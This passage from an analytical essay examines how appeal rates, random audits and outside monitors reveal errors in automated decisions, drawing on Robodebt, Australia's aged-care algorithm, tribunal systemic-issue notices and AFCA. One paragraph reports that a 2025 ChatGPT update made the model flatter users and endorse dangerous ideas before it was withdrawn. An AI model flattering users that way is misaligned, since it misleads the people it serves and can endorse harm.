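Differences in appeal rates can also mislead people about where errors cluster. Suppose a fault wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a rich district and 1,000 in a poor one, and 30 per cent of the first group appeal but only 3 per cent of the second. If every appeal succeeds, there will be 300 reversals in the rich district and 30 in the poor one. Someone looking at a map of reversals would think the fault was largely confined to the rich district, but the districts actually differ in their report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports for each actual incident.

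Pooling appeals answers part of Huq's objection. If one well-advised family's appeal exposes an outdated rent table, the operator can also correct decisions for people who would never have appealed. This works only if the operator looks for a shared cause, and it doesn't help with faults that mostly affect people who don't appeal.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies not rely on appeal outcomes alone to measure quality. Its reasons go beyond who has the money and legal help to appeal. People choose to appeal the cases they expect to win. Often only those who lost can appeal, so hardly anyone reviews mistaken approvals. An immigrant's decision to appeal may depend on whether they are detained, however poor the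 judge's reasoning was. Appeals can also take years, so their results are a poor guide to how the agency works now.

Ho and colleagues cite research on quality reviews which found that errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases together. They reasonably take this as a sign that unappealed cases can contain many errors, but it doesn't show that appealed and unappealed cases are alike. When few people appeal, unappealed cases make up nearly the whole caseload, so their error rate will be close to the overall rate even if appealed cases have a much higher one. In system B above, 20 per cent of all refusals are wrong, compared with 19.7 per cent of unappealed refusals and 33 per cent of appealed ones.

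The same authors still think appeals are useful for finding the officials, issues or types of case where an unusual share of appeals succeed. An agency can investigate an unusual group without knowing the true error rate in any group, but it has to act on what it finds. By the early 2000s, the US Social Security Administration had learned that its judges' decisions were sent back on appeal for much the same reasons from year to year, and that sending them back had done little to change how the judges decided cases.

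### When no reversals means nothing

A complete absence of reversals is evidence that a system works only if people who received wrong decisions could have had them reversed.

If nobody has a right to appeal, there are no appeals or reversals, so the reversal rate is undefined. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which runs school-leaving exams in many countries, cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students. According to Huq, students could not appeal the predicted part of the grade, which was the most controversial. There would therefore have been no reversals of those predictions, however bad they were.

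Lack of notice has the same effect. If a council's software moves a family down the housing queue and nobody tells them, they will not appeal, because they will assume the queue is slow. A letter that reports a decision without saying the person can challenge it is only a little better.

The person who hears appeals may also have no power to change the result. The chance of winning in the formula is then zero for everybody, so the reversal rate is zero whether 1 per cent or 90 per cent of decisions are wrong.

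Australia's system for assessing older people's need for care comes close to this. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority for help at home. The Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation of the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors have no legal authority to replace the algorithms' results, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate.

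In an earlier design, assessors could accept or adjust the results under official guidance from May 2025, and the tool had buttons for doing so, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian trade news site. Each adjustment would have recorded a professional's disagreement with the algorithm. If assessors had kept adjusting the results for people with one particular illness, the health department could have seen that in its own data within weeks. The department lost this source of information when assessors were no longer allowed to adjust results.

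A review can still change a result if the assessor entered something wrong, because the tool may give a different answer once someone corrects the entry. But if the fault is in the algorithm, rerunning it with the same facts will reproduce the fault. Reversals would then reveal mistakes in individual interviews but miss the mistakes most likely to form a large cluster. Interview mistakes are quite possible here. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, citing The Guardian, reports that the Ombudsman found the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

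Aged Care Guide, an Australian information site, lists 92 aged-care decisions that reviewers affirmed and 132 that they varied or set aside, along with 215 cases that people withdrew and 102 that had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on the merits of. That rate is high, but it doesn't show whether the algorithms were at fault without the reasons for each change. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since people may withdraw because they got what they wanted or because they gave up.

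The Ombudsman's investigation did not establish how often the tool gives a wrong result, because it did not test whether the results were clinically correct. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* nevertheless reports that he described many of the outcomes as inappropriate. He had complaints to draw on, including one from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such complaints are a good reason to check the algorithm, but an error rate can't be calculated from them. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the report, notes that the Ombudsman also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

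The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. A large number of assessments shows only that the tool has been used often, and someone still has to check a sample of its results against an independent clinical judgement. The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027, and expects to open a route for reviewing exceptional cases in January 2027. The Ombudsman wants a broader change that would let those responsible for assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate.

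### Random audits and their cost

A random audit does not depend on who appeals, because the auditor draws decisions by lot, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed. Someone then decides each case afresh, ideally without knowing the original outcome, since it is easy to agree with a decision one has already seen.

An audit of 400 refusals from each of the two systems at the start of this section would be enough to put them in the right order. It would find about 20 wrong refusals in system A and 80 in system B. The usual margin of error for a sample of *n* cases with an error rate *e* is

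$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}},$$

which gives 5 per cent for A, plus or minus 2.1 points, and 20 per cent for B, plus or minus 3.9 points. If each file takes two hours, 400 files take 800 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. Greater precision quickly becomes expensive, because halving the margin requires four times as many files.

Rare faults are a bigger problem. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a sample of 400 has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one example. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 files, and an auditor who finds a single example may well take it for an isolated slip. Ho and colleagues raise the related objection that simple random sampling can leave reviewers spending much of their time on types of case already known to have few errors.

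They suggest refining this with stratified sampling, which divides the cases into types and draws at random from each. An insurer with 9,000 small claims and 1,000 large ones might audit 200 of each. If 2 per cent of the small claims and 15 per cent of the large ones are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15, or 3.3 per cent. The plain average of 8.5 per cent would be far too high, because the insurer checked a larger share of the large claims. Drawing separately from each type also makes small groups less likely to be missed. If an auditor had drawn just ten of Australia's automatic benefit cancellations from after the 2022 change in the law and compared them with the new wording, the auditor would have found the same fault in all ten.

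Choosing which types of decision to review can also introduce bias. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration began the Bellmon Review, which at first singled out judges especially inclined to grant benefits. A review of such judges will mostly reveal wrong approvals, while appeals mostly reveal wrong refusals. The programme led to lawsuits and political opposition, which eventually ended it.

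The error rate found in even a properly drawn sample depends on the standard the auditors apply. Ho and colleagues describe an agency whose quality reviewers became more lenient without any formal change of standard, and they warn that pressure to report high accuracy can have this effect. They suggest having reviewers check one another's work and tracking appeals of decisions the reviewers had passed as error-free. If appeals overturn those decisions as often as unreviewed ones, the standard is probably too loose. The VA could apply this test to its 94 per cent figure by following the claims in its sample through higher-level review.

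Auditors may also be unable to tell from the file alone that a decision is wrong. HMRC's travel data would not have shown that a family had cancelled its flight to Portugal, so auditors would have had to look at payroll records or contact the family. Such a check takes more work than two hours of reading and imposes on people who have done nothing wrong.

These costs make a large monthly audit impractical, but an operator can combine a yearly audit with monthly appeal figures, and use a small extra audit to confirm an alarm. Suppose an audit of system B finds that 20 per cent of refusals are wrong, while the reversal rate is 33 per cent. If reviewers are nearly always right, wrongly refused people must be about twice as likely to appeal as correctly refused people. If the reversal rate later climbs to 46 per cent and that ratio still holds, about 30 per cent of refusals are now wrong. The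 operator can keep making this estimate at almost no cost, but it needs a new audit if it rewrites its refusal letters or changes how people appeal.

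## Why the operator should not be the only one who counts

Estimates like these are only as good as the counts behind them, so it matters who does the counting. The operator is the obvious choice, because it already holds most of the records. The argument against leaving the job to the operator alone has four premises:

- Each reviewer sees single cases, so only a pooled record shows a pattern.
- Whoever keeps the record decides what counts as a reversal.
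- The operator gains from a low count.
- A count changes nothing if nobody can publish it or act on it.

If these four claims are true, someone outside the operator must be able to count reversals, publish the result and demand a response. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the claims because the Royal Commission into it obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

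### How Robodebt raised debts

The Department of Human Services (DHS), later renamed Services Australia, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an extract from the Royal Commission's report posted on a law blog, explains the method. The law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. DHS instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and asked the person to explain any discrepancy. If they did not, DHS spread the income evenly over the period.

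Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages, so people who had worked for only part of a quarter appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people under Robodebt.

A person could ask DHS for an internal review and then apply to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. If the government disagreed with a decision, it could appeal to the second tier, where the case would become public.

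### What one case can reveal

The manager of DHS's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions a year for each employee. The staff had other work, but a few of them could probably have searched the decisions for the word "averaging".

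A reviewer can sometimes detect a pattern of errors without a pooled record. Terry Carney, a tribunal member and the law professor who wrote the 2026 article, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and ruled the same way four more times that year. The fault was in a rule that applied to everyone, so a reviewer who knew the law could recognise it from a single file.

A pooled record would still have shown how often the tribunal rejected averaging. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found 431 decisions, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114, so it rejected it in 79 per cent of these cases. The reasons matter more than the percentage, because the Royal Commission found that the 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law.

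Pooling matters more when a single case is ambiguous. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Doctors had noticed individual patients with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccines, but only analysis of the pooled reports showed that the extra risk appeared limited to younger men.

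Keeping all the reports in one place is not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau keeps a public database of complaints, but it passes each one to the bank involved, which has to respond to it individually. Researchers have found worrying trends in the data, yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted.

### What counts as a reversal

When the tribunal set aside a debt because averaging did not prove it, DHS collected other evidence, as the tribunal directed, and corrected that debt, but otherwise ignored the decision. DHS could truthfully record such a case as a debt recalculated on better evidence, which would not alert anyone to a cluster. A tribunal member could alert people to it by recording, just as truthfully, that DHS's method had failed.

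DHS also had ways to avoid a ruling. In 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. DHS recalculated the debt to zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case without having to defend averaging before a judge. A count of court defeats would have missed her case, although she no longer owed anything.

The best-known tribunal figures from the period depend just as much on definitions. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports figures that the newspaper obtained from the tribunal under freedom-of-information law. Between March 2016 and March 2017, people lodged 2,699 appeals against debt decisions by Centrelink, the part of DHS that paid benefits. The tribunal set aside 960 decisions, or 36 per cent of the appeals, and varied another 132, which raises the share to 40 per cent if they are counted. The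 article also reports that the tribunal set aside or varied 22 per cent of all Centrelink matters in 2015–16.

The 40 and 22 per cent figures don't show that Centrelink's decisions had become much worse, because the first covers only debts and the second covers every kind of Centrelink decision, including debts. If the tribunal had always changed 40 per cent of debt decisions and 15 per cent of the rest, and debts made up 28 per cent of the caseload, the overall figure would be 22 per cent without any decline in quality. The periods also overlap by only about four months. And 2,699 is the number of appeals lodged, some of which the tribunal may not yet have decided, so 40 per cent is not strictly a reversal rate.

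The tribunal could waive a correctly calculated debt because repaying it would cause serious hardship, so a decision to set aside a debt did not always mean that Centrelink had made an error.

The figures also show little about Robodebt. The Guardian warned that most of the cases were probably too early to involve it. DHS told a Senate inquiry that 106 people had applied to the tribunal about the online scheme between July 2016 and the end of February 2017. Even if all 106 had won, leaving them out would lower the share of changed decisions only from 40 to 38 per cent. However, DHS chose to count only appeals about the online scheme. It had already used averaging in a pilot and a manual version of the scheme in 2015, so there may have been more appeals about averaged debts.

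### What the operator gains from a low count

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. A count that showed the debts were unsound would have threatened those savings.

Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In late 2014 DSS's lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out any mention of averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

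In January 2017, as the press ran many stories about wrong debts, DHS assured DSS that it used averaging only as a last resort. DHS's own figures for 27 January showed that it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. Anyone with both the count and the total could have seen that averaging was the normal method.

DHS also affected what others could count. It disagreed with the tribunal's decisions on averaging, so it should have referred them to DSS to consider an appeal. Because it did not, the reasoning stayed private. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission concluded this had shielded DSS from bad publicity.

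It is harder to say how much of this was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but it found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It also blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure on staff and the "profound ignorance" of social security law in DHS's compliance branch. Even honest staff may fail to recognise a legal defeat as a sign of a wider fault if they do not know the law, so an outside count would help in that case too.

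A low count benefits the operator only for a time. Carney puts the eventual cost of repayments, cancelled debts and settlements at $2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had expected. An operator thinking ten years ahead would have wanted to know the truth in 2017. But admitting the fault would have hurt the operator immediately, while continuing hurt it only years later. An operator under the same pressure may also want to raise an alarm threshold as the count approaches it.

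### Why an independent Ombudsman did not stop it

Australia already had an independent body that could investigate, the Commonwealth Ombudsman. It opened an inquiry into Robodebt on 11 January 2017 and considered whether the scheme was lawful.

According to the Anti-Corruption Commission's chronology, DHS and DSS officials held a conference call on Sunday 15 January to prepare for their first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. Wilson later said she was surprised to learn on the call that DHS was using averaging at all. On the day of the meeting, one of her staff phoned a DSS lawyer, who vaguely remembered a conversation about needing to find a legal basis for averaging as a last resort. The lawyer's advice supported the practice but cited no legislation or case law.

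DSS gave the Ombudsman this new advice but not the advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed it over and claimed that DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data, so new legislation was no longer necessary. But the plan had included the chance to correct the data all along.

In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman decided not to question the legal authority for averaging and concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report to rebut journalists, academics, opposition politicians and a Senate committee. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but DHS persuaded him to leave it out of a follow-up report the next year.

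An independent monitor can do harm if it relies on the operator for its facts. The Ombudsman's approval probably reassured people who would not have believed DHS.

A count of reversals would probably not have changed the April 2017 report. Only 106 people had taken a case about the online scheme to the tribunal by the end of February, and Carney made his first ruling in March. By 2018 the tribunal had been rejecting averaged debts for about two years. A list of those decisions, with reasons, would have been a better check on DHS's explanations than writing to DHS again.

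Publication alone also achieved little. The Guardian published its totals in 2017, but they did not show why people had won, and DHS continued averaging for more than two years. In 2018 Carney published his legal argument in a journal. His article and another tribunal decision prompted DSS to ask an outside law firm for advice. That August DSS received the firm's draft advice that the method was not permissible, but it neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after two court cases and advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. The premise about publishing and acting therefore holds up well, though acting mattered more than publishing.

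### The parts of independence

A monitor is independent if the operator controls neither its data nor its findings. In practice, such a monitor needs access to raw outcomes and denominators, secure funding, freedom to publish and the power to make the operator respond. Nobody who examined Robodebt in 2017 had all of these.

| Body | Access to data | Publication | Power over DHS |
|---|---|---|---|
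| First-tier tribunal | Its own cases | Did not publish decisions | Could change a debt but not the method |
| Ombudsman | Complaints and what the departments supplied | Published reports | Could investigate and recommend |
| The Guardian | Totals from the tribunal | Published freely | None |

A monitor needs access to denominators, the totals that turn counts into rates. To tell whether DHS was using income averaging as a last resort, a monitor would have needed to know both that DHS had averaged the income of 99,404 people and that the online scheme had covered about 131,000 people by then.

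An outside counter's funding has to be secure enough to survive findings the government dislikes. Tony Abbott's government disbanded the Administrative Review Council after an efficiency review, before Robodebt began. The council had monitored how agencies applied administrative law and advised the attorney-general. Crikey, an Australian news site, argues that the council could have warned about Robodebt. This is possible, but the council would first have needed to see the unpublished tribunal decisions.

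Secure appointments matter for the same reason. The government did not renew Carney's term on the tribunal when it ended in September 2017. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Even so, a monitor whose job depends on the government's goodwill has a reason to be cautious.

Freedom to publish means the operator cannot veto the findings. The operator should be able to point out factual mistakes in a draft, but the monitor should have the final word. DHS employees had a good deal of input into the Ombudsman's 2017 report, which makes it hard to regard the conclusions as fully his own.

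A monitor could have the power to require an answer from the operator without having the power to switch off the system. It could set a date by which the operator must fix a suspected fault, take the dispute to court or explain in writing why there is no fault. The answer also has to be truthful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information. The government says it has since implemented both.

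An operator can still openly reject an outside finding. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on another method DSS was using to recalculate debts. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), DSS announced in October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead. This was better than ignoring unpublished decisions, because the people affected could learn of the disagreement and challenge it.

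### First, second and third parties

Dai and colleagues divide those who collect reports about a system into three groups. A first-party administrator runs the system itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A second-party administrator uses someone else's system. An example is a hospital that collects its clinicians' reports about software for writing up appointments. A third-party administrator is an outside organisation, such as a government agency or a charity.

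An operator can be a first party or a second party. DHS developed Robodebt, so it was a first party. An insurer that buys claims software from another company is a second party. It may be willing to report the software company's mistakes, but it can save money when the software wrongly refuses a claim. So even if a second party is independent of the developer, it may not be independent from the customer's point of view.

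A first party's main advantage is that it knows when it changed the software. It can also quickly collect more data and fix a fault itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse dangerous ideas. Users complained on social media, and about a week later OpenAI withdrew the update, which no outside body could have done. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was easy to demonstrate in a popular post. News of a fault that wrongly refuses benefits to a few hundred carers would not spread in the same way.

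A third party knows little beyond what people report, and it cannot change the system. It can apply pressure through the press or the courts, with mixed results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. In 2021 it found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of those videos. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

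Outside bodies can also be slow or wrong. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, more than three and a half years after the government abandoned averaging. The Ombudsman's first investigation took only three months, but it reached the wrong conclusion, and the departments contributed to that error.

Robodebt is also weaker evidence against internal counting than it first appears, because it shows what happens when an operator does not count, rather than when it counts badly. The Royal Commission found that neither DHS nor DSS had any system for reviewing tribunal decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman looked at four agencies in 2024 and found that most still had no agency-wide approach to learning from the tribunal. It recommended quarterly reports to senior managers on how often the tribunal overturned decisions, how many cases settled and how many people withdrew. An operator that did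 this properly could find many faults before any outsider did.

However, an operator that can act quickly may not choose to. DHS had the figures, the tribunal's reasoning and control of the software, but it took almost three years to stop after the public outcry of January 2017.

### Letting an outsider count the operator's data

As a compromise, the operator could supply case-level data and an outside monitor could do the counting. Each month the operator would send a file with one row for every decision, including those nobody appealed. Each row would give the date, the software version, how the system reached the result and how any appeal ended. The operator could run its own count on the same file and fix a fault without waiting for the monitor.

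This resolves much of the disagreement over definitions, because the monitor could separately count decisions the tribunal had varied, group settlements with reversals, or leave out debts the tribunal had waived for hardship. If the data had included a column showing whether DHS had averaged the person's income, The Guardian could have separated Robodebt from Centrelink's other debts in an afternoon.

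The operator could still leave out cases or describe them misleadingly. The monitor can find missing tribunal cases by comparing the file with the tribunal's own list, but that list doesn't include internal reviews. In *Don't feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*, Bill Shorten, a former minister for government services, gives totals of 19,780 internal reviews and 4,339 tribunal reviews related to Robodebt. A monitor could have checked only 18 per cent of all these reviews against the tribunal's list.

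To check the rest, the monitor would have to ask people directly. There was about one internal review for every 40 Robodebt debts, so a random sample of 1,000 debts would include about 25 that had been reviewed internally. Provided everyone replied, the sample would almost certainly reveal at least one missing case if DHS had left a fifth of reviews out of its file. The chance would fall to about 72 per cent if DHS had left out only one in 20.

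To catch misleading descriptions, the monitor should receive the text of each tribunal decision along with the operator's reason code, and compare the two in a sample of cases. If DHS had coded Carney's first ruling as "new evidence", anyone who read the ruling would have noticed that the code didn't match it.

The monitor also can't count what the operator never recorded or can't easily extract, such as the number of long Child Benefit forms HMRC sent out. The operator and the monitor therefore need to agree on which data columns to include while the operator is still designing the software, when adding one takes little work.

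## Tribunals, ombudsmen and regulators that look for patterns

Few of the bodies that look for patterns today receive a file of every decision. Most work from the cases people bring to them, and someone has to notice that several are alike.

### Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. According to its President, Kyrou, it finalises over 65,000 cases a year and reviews decisions made under more than 400 federal legislative instruments. With that many cases, no president could personally know which ones point to a wider fault.

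Under section 197(5)(f) of the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024, which drew on the lessons of Robodebt, the leader of each area of the tribunal, such as social security or tax, is responsible for identifying systemic issues in that area's cases and reporting them to the President. Under section 193(i), the President is responsible for informing ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, which the Act revived. Section 294B then gives the minister or agency three months to tell the Council what it has done or plans to do. The Council does not have to hold an inquiry, but its annual report must describe each notice and any response.

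Kyrou has extended the search to all members and staff. A protocol sets out how they can bring a possible systemic issue to him, usually through the leader of their area, and gives six examples of what to look for. These include an agency regularly misapplying the law or regularly failing to follow the tribunal's orders. All six examples use the word "regular" or "regularly", but none gives a number. If Kyrou thinks an issue may be systemic, he writes to the agency's head for comments before deciding whether to issue a notice. He publishes any notice on the tribunal's website.

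The tribunal's president, Kyrou, had issued two notices of systemic issue by July 2026. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *President issues first notice of systemic issue* (2024) dates the earlier one to 16 December 2024. It arose when the Department of Social Services (DSS) refused to follow one tribunal ruling on how it apportioned people's income. Kyrou noticed this himself and asked whether agencies should follow the tribunal's interpretation until a court overturns it. He did not need to wait for more cases, because DSS had openly decided how it would treat them.

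The Administrative Review Council (2025) declined in March 2025 to hold an inquiry into the notice, and in May decided to write a general statement on how agencies should carry out such decisions. It published the statement in June 2026, 18 months after the notice.

### The employee who noticed the tax refunds

The 2025 notice concerns families who, according to Services Australia, received too much family assistance and have to repay some of it. Services Australia passes details of the debt to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). If the family is due an income tax refund, the ATO's software automatically puts all or part of it towards the debt.

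The software does not account for the family's circumstances. It can take a mother's whole refund even if she has shown that repaying $1,500 at once would cause her severe hardship and has agreed to pay $50 a fortnight instead, because it does not check for a repayment plan. *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025) explains that ignoring such circumstances may be a legal error that allows the Commissioner of Taxation to reverse the decision. The ATO's letters did not mention this possibility or any other way to challenge the loss of a refund.

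A registry employee at the tribunal noticed that similar cases kept arriving from families in hardship and told the leader of the relevant area, who told Kyrou. Kyrou wrote to the Commissioner on 22 August 2025, received a reply on 12 September and issued the notice four days later.

A count of reversals would probably have missed this pattern. When families applied to the tribunal, DSS argued that the tribunal could not hear the case because the Commissioner, not DSS, had taken the refund. The tribunal moved some of these cases to its tax area, where the Commissioner argued that no law made the decision reviewable. In other cases the Commissioner returned the money, and the applicant withdrew. Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* covers the McNair case. The tribunal dismissed McNair's application in October 2025 because it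 had no jurisdiction, but acknowledged that his case had highlighted a systemic issue.

Suppose 40 families apply, 25 withdraw after getting their refunds back, and the tribunal dismisses the other 15 applications. The tribunal will record no reversals, although most of the families got what they wanted. The registry employee could see the pattern because each application, whatever its outcome, described what had happened to the family.

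It is hard to tell from the notice how many decisions were wrong. The ATO reported about 185,000 of these transactions in 2023–24 and 156,000 in 2024–25, but many of the families may have been able to spare the money. Kyrou writes only that "multiple" people had applied to the tribunal, and points out that not everyone affected applies.

The ATO told Kyrou that it had been working on the problem with other agencies since May 2024, so it already knew about the problem when it made all 156,000 of the 2024–25 transactions. It also conceded that the shortcomings were significant and needed urgent attention. The tribunal therefore helped mainly by making the fault public and setting a deadline for a reply, rather than by discovering it. The ATO (2025) publicly acknowledged the issue the day after the notice.

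The notice also showed a possible gap in the Act. Section 193(i) covers systemic issues "related to the making of reviewable decisions", and both agencies said that taking a refund was not a reviewable decision. Kyrou argued for a broad reading of the section and relied on two of his more general functions in case he was wrong. The ATO did not object, but another agency might. If its objection succeeded, the President might be unable to use section 193(i) for faults that nobody can appeal and that therefore never produce a reversal.

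The Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 24 November 2025* (2025) records that the Council accepted that the issue was systemic and decided to hold an inquiry. Kyrou stays out of the room when the Council discusses his notices. The Council's *ARC Recovery by the Commissioner of Taxation of Family Assistance Debts Inquiry* sets out the questions, including how the ATO uses automation to exercise a discretionary power and whether a person with a repayment plan owes the whole debt at the moment the software takes the refund. The Council planned to report between July and September 2026. According to its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026), it was still developing its recommendations at the end of July, and the government had introduced a bill to address parts of the problem.

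### The chance that somebody notices

The tribunal's procedure worked in the refund case because one person saw enough similar files. Whether that happens depends partly on how an organisation distributes its work.

Suppose a fault produces 40 appeals in a year, and a registry assigns them at random among 20 employees. Each employee will see two on average. If an employee needs to see five before suspecting a pattern, each has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing that many, and there is roughly a two in three chance that at least one of the 20 will. If a team of four handles all the appeals of that type, each employee will see ten on average, so at least one must see ten or more.

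Specialisation therefore makes patterns easier to notice, but it does not help with a fault that affects several types of case. People also forget old files, change jobs and differ in what strikes them as odd. Searching the applications for words such as "refund" and "repayment plan" would be a useful addition to the protocol, because it would not depend on who opened which file.

Two notices in the tribunal's first 21 months may mean that serious systemic issues are rare, or that staff miss most of them. To find out which, a reviewer could read a few hundred randomly chosen closed cases and look for patterns that nobody reported.

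### The Australian Financial Complaints Authority

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) has a firmer duty to look for patterns. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms, requires AFCA to identify systemic issues in the complaints it receives, refer them and report them to regulators. Firms must also look for such issues in the complaints they receive.

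A case usually starts when AFCA's staff see that a complaint may involve a problem affecting other customers. AFCA raises the issue with the firm and may investigate how the fault arose and whom it affected. If it confirms a systemic issue, it reports this to ASIC or another regulator, such as the privacy regulator. AFCA then keeps working with the firm until the firm has fixed the cause and compensated customers where necessary, unless ASIC is already pursuing the same remedy. Like the tribunal, AFCA does not say how many complaints start this process.

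AFCA's *Systemic Issues Insights Report* for January to June 2025 gives these totals:

| Measure | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Detailed investigations | 86 |
| Systemic issues reported to regulators | 50 |
| Consumers and small businesses affected | 342,194 |
| Refunds and other payments | $3.4 million |

Of the 50 issues, 18 were in banking and finance, 15 in superannuation (pension savings), 11 in general insurance and 6 in life insurance. Some investigations probably started in one half-year and ended in another, so the figures don't show that AFCA confirmed 58 per cent of its suspicions. The payments come to about $10 for each person affected, which is a poor measure of the harm because some people needed a corrected credit file, and that may be worth far more to someone applying for a mortgage.

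One AFCA case involved a lender that wrongly refused requests for help from customers in financial hardship. Staff had made mistakes, and the lender's software had sent refusal letters automatically when someone entered the wrong status code. In some cases nobody had assessed the request or tried to contact the customer. After AFCA investigated, the lender searched its records and found 228 incorrect refusal notices between 2022 and 2024. At one or two a week, these errors might never have made a weekly total of complaints look unusual, especially as some customers would have accepted the refusal. Once AFCA had asked about the cause, the lender could find the other affected customers without waiting for them to complain.

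Another firm failed to act on error logs that credit reporting bodies had sent it about closed accounts that still appeared as open on customers' credit files. It let 2,315 of these logs build up over several years before clearing them and inviting customers to ask for an assessment of their losses. By February 2025 only 92 had done so, and the firm had offered 58 of them a total of just over $70,000. Requiring customers to opt in has the same weakness as relying on appeals, since people who don't read or understand the letter get nothing.

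Jacobson's *AFCA releases latest systemic issues insights* lists automation failures as one of the main themes in AFCA's report for the second half of 2025. AFCA warned about firms that treat a system's output as final without enough human oversight, settings that make no allowance for exceptions, and firms that cannot see clearly how well their contractors' systems are working.

AFCA's case studies do not name the firm involved. This may make firms more willing to cooperate, but customers who read about the wrongful hardship refusals can't tell whether to ask for their own cases to be reopened. They depend on the firm to find and contact them, and on AFCA and ASIC to make sure it does.

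### Investigations that start with complaints

An ombudsman can see a pattern in complaints even when there is no appeal process and so no reversals to count. Between 2020 and 2023, the Canadian province of Ontario ran five programmes that paid families for disruption to their children's schooling. The education ministry paid whoever applied first for a child, without checking who had custody. A parent could lose the money to a former partner who had no contact with the child, and the ministry told parents to work it out between themselves.

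Ombudsman Ontario's *Ombudsman investigation finds Ministry of Education direct payment programs unfairly denied payments* (2026) reports more than 200 complaints to the Ombudsman about the five programmes. By the last programme, the ministry had received tens of thousands of complaints, more than it could answer. These would have covered many problems, but even a small sample should have shown the same custody problem recurring. Instead, the ministry carried eligibility over from earlier programmes into two later ones, so some parents who had been wrongly denied one payment were automatically denied the next.

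The Ombudsman found that hundreds of families had missed out on money they were entitled to. The exact number is unknown because the ministry did not track payments to the wrong person. The report came out in June 2026, about three years after the last programme, too late to stop the errors it described. The ministry accepted all 14 recommendations, which concern future programmes.

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority issued a decision on the ride-hailing company Uber after complaints from 171 people. The decision is under appeal. The investigation did not begin with a statistical test. EU data protection law requires an authority to deal with each complaint and investigate it as far as appropriate, so in principle one complaint is enough to start an investigation. The authority can demand information from the company, order changes and impose fines, which gives it much more leverage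 than an ombudsman who can only recommend.

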